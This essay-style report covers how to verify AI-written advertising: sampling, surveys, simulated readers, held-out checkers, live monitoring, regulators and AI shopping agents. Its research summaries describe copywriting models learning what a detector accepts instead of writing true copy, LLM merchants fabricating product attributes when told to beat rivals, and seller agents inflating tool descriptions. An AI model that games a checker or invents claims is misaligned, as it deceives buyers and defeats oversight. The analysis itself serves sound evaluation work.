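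$$(1-p)^{300}$$

A rate of 1% would produce a clean sample about 4.9% of the time, just under the 5% that 95% confidence allows. A rate of 0.5% would produce one 22% of the time, so the company can't rule it out.

In the example with the medium threshold, 40 of the 9,350 advertisements that passed are misleading, a rate of 0.43%. A sample of 300 would contain none of them about 28% of the time. As a rule of thumb, finding no misleading advertisements in a sample of $n$ shows that the rate is below about $3/n$, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes a sample of around 3,000.

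This calculation assumes that the reviewers notice every fault. If they miss one in five, a clean sample of 300 shows only that the fault rate is below about 1.2%. The sample must also be random. Reading the advertisements that scored just below the threshold is a good way to find faults, but it doesn't give a fair estimate of the overall rate.

*RAVEN* (2025) describes a working review system for video advertisements in which advertisers can appeal rejections, and the developers use both wrong flags and missed violations to improve the model. Appeals can't replace sampling, because advertisers have a good reason to report wrong flags but hardly any will report that their own misleading advertisement got through.

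### Testing what readers take away

Documents can settle whether the Lark gives 800 lumens for 20 hours, but not whether readers think the advertisement promises this. In disputes over implied claims, each side may hire an expert to survey potential buyers.

As in the earlier commuter survey, the researcher randomly assigns people to see either the disputed advertisement or a control. The control should match the original in everything except the disputed element. For the Lark, it could keep the picture and price but replace the battery line with "800 lumens for 2 hours, or a 100-lumen flash for 20."

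The survey starts with open questions, such as "What does this advertisement tell you about the light?" These don't suggest an answer, but they miss beliefs that people hold but don't think to mention. Someone also has to sort the answers into categories without knowing which advertisement each person saw.

Closed questions come afterwards. For example, the answer options for "How long does the light last at its brightest setting?" might be 2, 10 or 20 hours, "the advertisement doesn't say" and "don't know". Closed questions find more of the false beliefs but also encourage guessing. Leading questions make the guessing worse, and many people would say "yes" to "Does the light last 20 hours at full brightness?" just to be polite.

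The share misled is the difference between the two groups, which was 22% in the commuter example. With 200 people in each group instead of 100, the 95% confidence interval would narrow to about 14% to 30%. American courts have no fixed cut-off, though some have found net shares of around 15% persuasive.

The result can depend on the choice of control advertisement. If the control still implied 20 hours, both groups would form the false belief and the disputed advertisement would look harmless. If the control also changed the picture and the price, the cause of any difference between the groups would be unclear.

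Surveys are most worthwhile for phrases that appear in thousands of headlines, such as "up to". The company can also use the results as examples with known answers to test the automatic checker.

### Simulated readers

A company could ask a language model to play the 400 respondents for a few pounds. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, provides the closest evidence on whether this would work. Yi gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, only public statements that fact-checkers had investigated and some context. The models could often work out what a reader would probably conclude, but were much less reliable at identifying how a statement misled people, particularly when it left something out.

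A checker with the Lark's fact file would have an advantage, because the file contains what the advertisement omits. But Yi's labels came from source material and fact-checkers' evidence, so a model could agree with them and still misjudge what share of commuters would be misled. A model also reads all the small print, which few people scrolling on a phone will do.

If the model misunderstands how people read "up to", running the simulation 400 times won't help, because all 400 simulated readers will probably make the same mistake and the narrow confidence interval will be meaningless. Before relying on simulated readers, a company should run them on advertisements it has already tested on people. The simulated difference between the disputed and control versions should match the human one, including for products the company didn't use when writing the prompts.

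Until they pass such a test, simulated readers are more useful for suggesting what an advertisement might imply. A reviewer can dismiss a bad suggestion in a minute and turn a good one into a question for a survey of people.

### When the writer has trained against the checker

A checker's error rates apply to the kind of copy the company measured them on. They stop applying once the company trains the copywriting model against the checker, because that training penalises only the faults the checker can detect.

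Suppose the checker catches 160 of 200 misleading advertisements before training. After training, the model writes only 100 misleading ones, but 80 use wording the checker misses. The number of misleading advertisements that get through doubles from 40 to 80, even though the fall in correct flags from 160 to 20 looks like a great success.

In *R^3*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a violation detector at the Chinese technology company Tencent to train a model that rewrites the speech and on-screen text of video advertisements the platform has rejected. The model earns a reward when the detector passes the new version. A model trained only to imitate good rewrites produced compliant text 82.6% of the time. Further training with a reward mainly for passing the detector raised this to 89.9%, but the model also changed more sentences, 11.3 per advertisement instead of 7.7. The final version,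 with added rewards for coherence and fewer edits, produced compliant text 85.5% of the time.

The paper doesn't say what judged compliance in the test. If it was the same detector, some of the improvement may have come from learning what that detector accepts. The instructions also require the model to keep the original commercial intent, and the coherence judge gives full marks for replacing banned terms with "compliant synonyms". The system has no evidence about the product, so it can't check whether the new wording is true, and a false claim could pass the detector once synonyms replace its banned terms.

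A company therefore needs a held-out checker, which plays no part in training. The judges that give Baidu's INTERACTOR feedback on its drafts couldn't serve as one, and neither could copies of them. A held-out checker should use a different underlying model, separately written instructions and examples labelled by different people. The company can then compare pass rates on the held-out checker and the one used in training, as Meta compared scores from its two reward models for AdLlama.

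A second checker adds more when its mistakes differ from the first's. Two checkers that each catch 80% of misleading copy would together catch 96% if their errors were independent, but only 80% if they missed the same advertisements. If a person reviewed everything that either checker flagged, the number of wrong flags would also rise from 490 to as many as 980.

A held-out checker becomes less independent the more the team uses it. If the team tries 20 versions of the copywriting model and releases the one with the best held-out score, it has also begun to select for errors that this checker misses. The team can limit this by using the held-out checker only for release decisions and replacing it from time to time. It should also have people read a new random sample of the chosen version's copy, including copy that both checkers passed, and keep their verdicts out of training until it has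 decided whether to release that version.

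## Watching live campaigns

Copy that passes every check can still mislead people once it is running. Suppose the Lark shop approves five versions of its bicycle light advertisement, and the checker misses the fault in "800 lumens. Up to 20 hours of light." If that version gets the most clicks, the delivery system will show it more often, and it could soon make up 70% of the advertisements people see.

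The same thing can happen across a whole company. In the earlier example with the medium threshold, 0.43% of the advertisements that passed were misleading. If each got three times as many impressions as an honest one, they would account for about 1.3% of impressions. A company that samples its live copy should therefore sample impressions rather than texts.

If the company retrains its model on new click data, the next model may write more lines like this one. The company should therefore record which model wrote each advertisement and test every new model.

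Facts can also change after an advertisement goes live. "£35, delivery included" becomes false when the shop raises the price to £39. PPC Land reports that by the end of 2025 Google reviewed most new responsive search ads, which combine headlines and descriptions automatically, when they were submitted. This review can't catch a price that changes a week later. If the shop keeps the notes that match each claim to a document, then when the price changes, software can find and pause every live advertisement that relies on the price list.

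### What to track for each version

A kept purchase is one the buyer hasn't returned or cancelled by the end of the return period. The shop should track four figures for each version of an advertisement.

| Measure | What a high figure may mean | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints per 100 purchases | Buyers expected something the product lacks | A faulty batch, late deliveries |
| Refunds per 100 purchases | The same | Unwanted gifts, damage in the post |
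| Cancellations per 100 subscriptions | The copy hid a condition or a later price rise | Customers no longer need the service |
| Clicks per kept purchase | The page or the product disappoints people | A slow page, an audience that is only curious |

Suppose the shop randomly assigns people to see one of two lines for the Lark.

| | "800 lumens for 2 hours, or a 100-lumen flash for 20." | "800 lumens. Up to 20 hours of light." |
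|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Clicks | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Purchases | 40 | 46 |
| Returns | 3 | 14 |
| Kept purchases | 37 | 32 |
| Advertising cost per kept purchase, at 30p a click | £8.11 | £12.19 |

The misleading line gets more clicks and purchases, so a delivery system that optimised for either would favour it. It leads to five fewer kept purchases, though that gap could easily be chance. The return rates are more informative, at 30% for the misleading line and 7.5% for the other, because chance would produce a gap that wide only about 1% of the time.

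The comparison works only if the shop waits for the return period to end. It also needs random assignment, so the shop could reserve a tenth of its traffic for it. If one advertisement sells too few lights to judge, the shop can pool the results of every advertisement that uses "up to".

A shop can act on a specific complaint without statistics. If one cyclist writes that the light went out after two hours, the shop can check the laboratory report and withdraw the line from its advertising the same day.

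### A penalty based on complaints

An online marketplace has a harder task than a shop because it doesn't hold the evidence for its sellers' claims. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a marketplace whose only information is how many buyers complain. Language models acted as merchants, writing listings for products from real catalogues. The four models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, are well behind those on sale in December 2026.

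The team first tested whether an honesty instruction was enough. They told merchants to list an attribute only if the product had it, but also pressured them to beat their rivals. Between 63% and 80% of the claims the merchants added had no basis in the product's full record. Across six wordings of the instruction, the rate ranged from 43% to 93%. A warning that false claims would bring complaints and a penalty helped most, but only with the two closed models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

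These rates show what models do when their instructions conflict. One version of the competitive pressure gave merchants the "ONLY objective" of beating competitors on attractiveness. Another ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers", and a model could easily count the request for honesty as one of those disclaimers.

The researchers also withheld some true attributes of every listing from the merchants. A merchant that guessed a withheld attribute correctly got credit for a true claim, so the rates leave out lucky guesses. A writer with a complete fact file would have less reason to guess. The paper isn't entirely clear about whether attributes were withheld, because its appendix describes the merchants as receiving both the true attributes and the published ones.

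In the simulation, the complaint rate $D$ in each round is

$$D = p_{\text{det}}\,H + p_{\text{false}}\,(1-H) + \varepsilon$$

Here $H$ measures how much harm the merchant's false claims do, and can be read roughly as the share of buyers they mislead. The chance that a misled buyer complains is $p_{\text{det}}$, the chance that a satisfied buyer complains by mistake is $p_{\text{false}}$, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The marketplace sees only $D$. It then lowers the merchant's reputation $r$, which runs from 0 to 1 and appears as a star rating out of five, by the penalty

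$$P = c\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\; D-\tau)$$

The marketplace does not penalise complaint rates up to the allowance $\tau$, which it sets a little above the rate among the sellers with the fewest complaints, assuming those sellers are nearly honest. The strength of the penalty is $c$. The factor $1+\lambda r$ increases the penalty for highly rated sellers, because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less and so complain less often when misled. In their simulation, $\tau$ was about 0.075 and $\lambda$ about 3.6.

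Suppose that 5% of satisfied buyers and half of misled buyers complain, that $c$ is 1, and that reputation recovers a tenth of the way to five stars each round. A four-star merchant who misleads 20% of buyers gets a complaint rate of 14%, which is 6.5 points over the allowance. The penalty is 3.88 × 0.065, or about 0.25, and the rating falls to about 2.8 stars. An honest merchant gets complaints from 5% of buyers and no penalty. If the penalty equaled the complaint rate, with no allowance, that honest merchant would end up with 2.5 stars.

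The allowance also lets some deception go unpunished. In this example, a merchant could mislead about 5.6% of buyers without exceeding it.

Yang and colleagues compared their penalty with five others and with no penalty. Their penalty gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models. It was the only penalty under which honest sellers kept all their sales. They kept 89% when the team removed the allowance, 91% under a strong constant penalty, and 96% under three established methods for scoring or monitoring sellers.

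The penalty alone barely changed what the merchants wrote. They became more honest only when software also added a note to their prompts after their rating fell. The note said their last change to the listing was hurting them and they should reverse it. When the note stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run, fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points for the two open models and by 17 and 34 points for the closed ones.

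Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, since the merchants became honest when lying reduced their sales. But every merchant that got the note was also penalized, so the models may simply have obeyed an instruction to undo their last change. A marketplace also can't add a note to the prompt of an agent that the seller runs. It can still reduce a dishonest merchant's sales, which protects buyers even if the listings stay false.

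Whether the penalty works depends on how often real people complain, which the simulation can't show because its complaints came from the formula. An honest shop that makes only 20 sales in a round has a 26% chance of getting at least two mistaken complaints, which would put it over the allowance. A rival could also push it over the allowance with false complaints. But if fewer than 7.5% of misled buyers complain, a seller of useless vitamins can mislead every customer without being penalized.

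### Regulators, archives and rivals

Outside monitors can look for problems that buyers don't notice or don't report. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) has gone furthest with this. Proactive work took up 5% of its regulatory resources in 2012 and 45% by the end of 2025, according to ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025*. Its Active Ad Monitoring system collects advertisements from social media, search engines and websites. AI models flag those that may break a rule, and the ASA's experts decide what to do.

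The ASA's *Performance against our 2025 objectives* reports that the system processed 59.6 million advertisements and possible advertisements in 2025, and that 68 of the year's 298 formal rulings came from the authority's data science work. In total, the ASA had 22,383 advertisements amended or removed. All but 399 were for prescription-only medicines, which companies may not advertise to the British public. Software can often recognise these advertisements from their words and pictures alone, but the ASA needs the shop's test report to judge whether a bicycle light lasts 20 hours.

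ASA's *Pulse Report* (2025) gives rare accuracy figures for a language model used on real advertisements. The ASA used a model to check nearly 6,000 advertisements for alcohol and related products against every rule in the alcohol section of its code. Experts then reviewed the flags and a sample of the advertisements the model passed. About 40% of the flags were possible breaches, and the model found about 65% of the advertisements with possible problems, including some that had never drawn a complaint. Of the advertisements for alcohol-free drinks, 48% had potential problems, almost always because they didn't clearly state the alcohol content.

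Monitoring can also show whether a ruling has changed an industry's behaviour. After its 2023 rulings against airlines over words such as "sustainable" and "eco-friendly", the ASA checked about 140,000 advertisements and found five clear breaches. It is hard to say how much the rulings achieved without a matching count from before them, but airlines now seem to avoid the worst claims.

Anyone can do some of this work with ad libraries, the public archives that platforms keep of the advertisements they run. The ASA gained automated access to Meta's and Google's archives in 2025, according to ASA and CAP's *Mid year report 2025*. But Meta's public library leaves out American commercial advertisements that have stopped running, so there may be no public record of a misleading version that ran for two days.

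In the United States, the advertising industry set up the National Advertising Division (NAD) in 1971 in response to calls for government regulation. The NAD belongs to a non-profit organisation, BBB National Programs, and judges whether national advertising is truthful. Competitors bring many of its cases. They often know a product well enough to recognise a false claim, and they lose sales if nobody challenges it.

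The NAD also opens cases itself. In August 2026 it closed one about SafelyYou, which sells an AI system for detecting falls in care homes and had advertised "over 99% accuracy". Kilpatrick Townsend's *AI Claims Under the Microscope* says the NAD often opens its own cases when consumers can't easily check a health or safety claim. BBB National Programs' *In National Advertising Division Challenge, Midi Health Permanently Discontinues Challenged Claims* (2026) reports another monitoring case, announced in February, in which the online menopause clinic Midi Health permanently dropped the claims the NAD had challenged. Such cases cover some of the claims that a complaint-based penalty would miss, but the NAD judges cases individually, so it can reach only a tiny share of model-written copy.

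### What a platform loses by removing bad advertisements

A platform earns money from a misleading advertisement for as long as it runs, and loses money when it removes an honest one by mistake. If only one in four flagged advertisements is misleading, a platform that removes them all gives up the revenue from three honest advertisements for each misleading one. It therefore has a financial reason to set a high threshold for removal and let more misleading copy through, even if nobody at the company wants to help dishonest sellers.

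In July 2026 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, published a draft code with nearly 40 measures against scam advertisements, including bans that stop scammers from opening new accounts. Advanced Television's *Ofcom* (2026) reports that the regulator thinks technology firms haven't done enough in the UK, where advertisers spend more than £40 billion a year online. Once in force, the code will for the first time legally require the largest platforms to have robust measures against scam advertisements. It targets fraud, so it would do little about a real shop that exaggerates a product's battery life.

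Google reported blocking 8.3 billion advertisements in 2025, according to PPC Land, but that count doesn't show how many misleading ones ran, or for how long. A platform could estimate this by having outside reviewers check a random sample of impressions and publishing the results.

### Labels on AI-made advertisements

Two new laws require some advertisers to disclose their use of AI. New York's has applied since 9 June 2026 and covers AI-made people in advertisements ("synthetic performers"). Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August and requires companies to label deep fakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, video or audio that people could mistake for real.

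Neither law requires the Lark shop to label a headline that a model wrote. Article 50 requires companies to disclose AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An advertisement for a bicycle light is unlikely to count as such text. The article also requires developers of text generators to mark their output in a way that software can detect, though shoppers wouldn't see the mark. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt from this requirement.

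In June, EuroCommerce, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Ikea, asked the EU to narrow its transparency duty further by exempting AI-made advertisements that aren't intended to mislead (Claims Journal, *AI-Generated Ads Should Be Exempt From EU Transparency Rules, Retail Association Says*, 2026). Its example was a generated living room behind a real sofa. It argues that shoppers will ignore labels if nearly every picture has one.

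That is a reasonable worry, but intention is a poor test because a generated room can make a sofa look bigger than it is even if nobody meant it to. An exemption for pictures that show the product accurately would fit the association's example better.

Few advertisers seem to say in their copy when an ad uses AI. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study by Resemble AI, which sells software for detecting AI-made media. In September the company scanned 37,768 images and videos from Facebook and Instagram ads, and its software flagged 3,379 (8.9%) as AI-made. The copy accompanying the flagged files mentioned AI in only two cases.

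This doesn't measure how many advertisers broke the law, because the study couldn't establish where most of the advertisements ran, and only 46% of the fakes it classified showed a person. A search of the copy would also miss a label inside the picture. If the software wrongly flagged even 1% of genuine files, about a tenth of its flags would be mistakes. But two in 3,379 is so low that disclosure is probably rare even where the law requires it. Labels can reduce clicks, so an advertiser has little reason to add one before its rivals do.

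An AI label wouldn't help a cyclist find out how long the light lasts anyway. Labels are more useful when the use of AI is itself the deception, as with an invented customer. In MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026), a vice-president of the NAD points out that a virtual persona "cannot have used a product and experienced its benefits."

### Copy written for AI shopping agents

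Some shoppers now ask an AI agent to find a product, and the agent reads the listings for them. A click or selection then records the agent's choice rather than a person's response. A company that trained its copywriting model on those selections would be training it to write copy that AI agents choose.

Language models and people can favor different copy. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) had five language models rank Amazon listings for realistic shopping requests, with ten listings for each request. The study rewrote one listing in each group and measured how far that listing moved. Rewriting it in the style of an advertisement lowered it by 1.2 to 2.3 places on average, depending on the model. The study then used another model to improve the rewriting instructions through repeated testing. The improved advertising instruction moved listings by between −0.1 and +0.5 places.

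The team started from 15 different instructions. The improved versions generally called for clear structure and words that shoppers were likely to use, and they kept the requirement to preserve the facts. At first, all five ranking models flagged every listing written under instructions to use extreme superlatives as questionable, and with GPT-5 these listings fell by about four places. After the team improved these instructions in a similar way, the models flagged fewer than 8% of the listings, and the listings rose slightly.

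This is encouraging for honest sellers, but the researchers had told the ranking models to move manipulative descriptions down. The models also saw only the text, so they could react to a suspicious tone but couldn't check a plausible figure. Yang and colleagues tested invented features without that warning. Their model buyers preferred a listing with one false feature to the honest version at least 80% of the time. An agent that resists hype may therefore still favor a listing with a specific, calmly worded false claim.

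*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when every seller uses a model to compete for buyers that are AI agents. Ten real data tools competed to answer questions such as what an Amazon product costs. The researchers had run every tool in advance, so they knew which ones could answer. In each of 19 rounds, seller agents could rewrite their tools' descriptions. The researchers told them only to get their tools selected more often, and didn't mention honesty or rivals. The buyers were two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which saw only the descriptions. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten Instagram tools.

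All five seller models added claims that their tools couldn't meet, but four did so only mildly, and buyers kept finding tools that worked. With Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the final Amazon descriptions averaged 4.7 claims that the seller's own sample output contradicted, compared with at most 0.8 for the other models. The descriptions also became so alike that buyers took the first tool listed 61% to 79% of the time. Buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, where choosing at random would have given 28%, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

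In a shorter test, one sentence asking Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools returned reduced exaggeration to a mild level. Honesty instructions failed in the simulation by Yang and colleagues, but the sellers in this test used a newer model, had a real sample of their tool's output, and weren't told to win at any cost. An honesty instruction probably works best when the writer has the facts and nothing else in the prompt contradicts it. A marketplace can't count on those conditions, because each seller writes its own prompt.

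Warning signs appeared in the tools' descriptions but not in the market's selection counts, since the tools with inflated claims were gaining customers. In every market where buyers' success collapsed, unsupported claims rose above the highest level seen in the mild markets within the first three rewrites, and no later than the round in which success began to fall. A marketplace could therefore intervene early by comparing new descriptions with sample output.

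Tang and colleagues also suggest that platforms show each tool's actual record next to its description. For a data tool, the platform can check whether each call returned what the buyer asked for. For a bicycle light, the nearest equivalent is the return rate, and buyers still have to use the light to find out whether it lasts.
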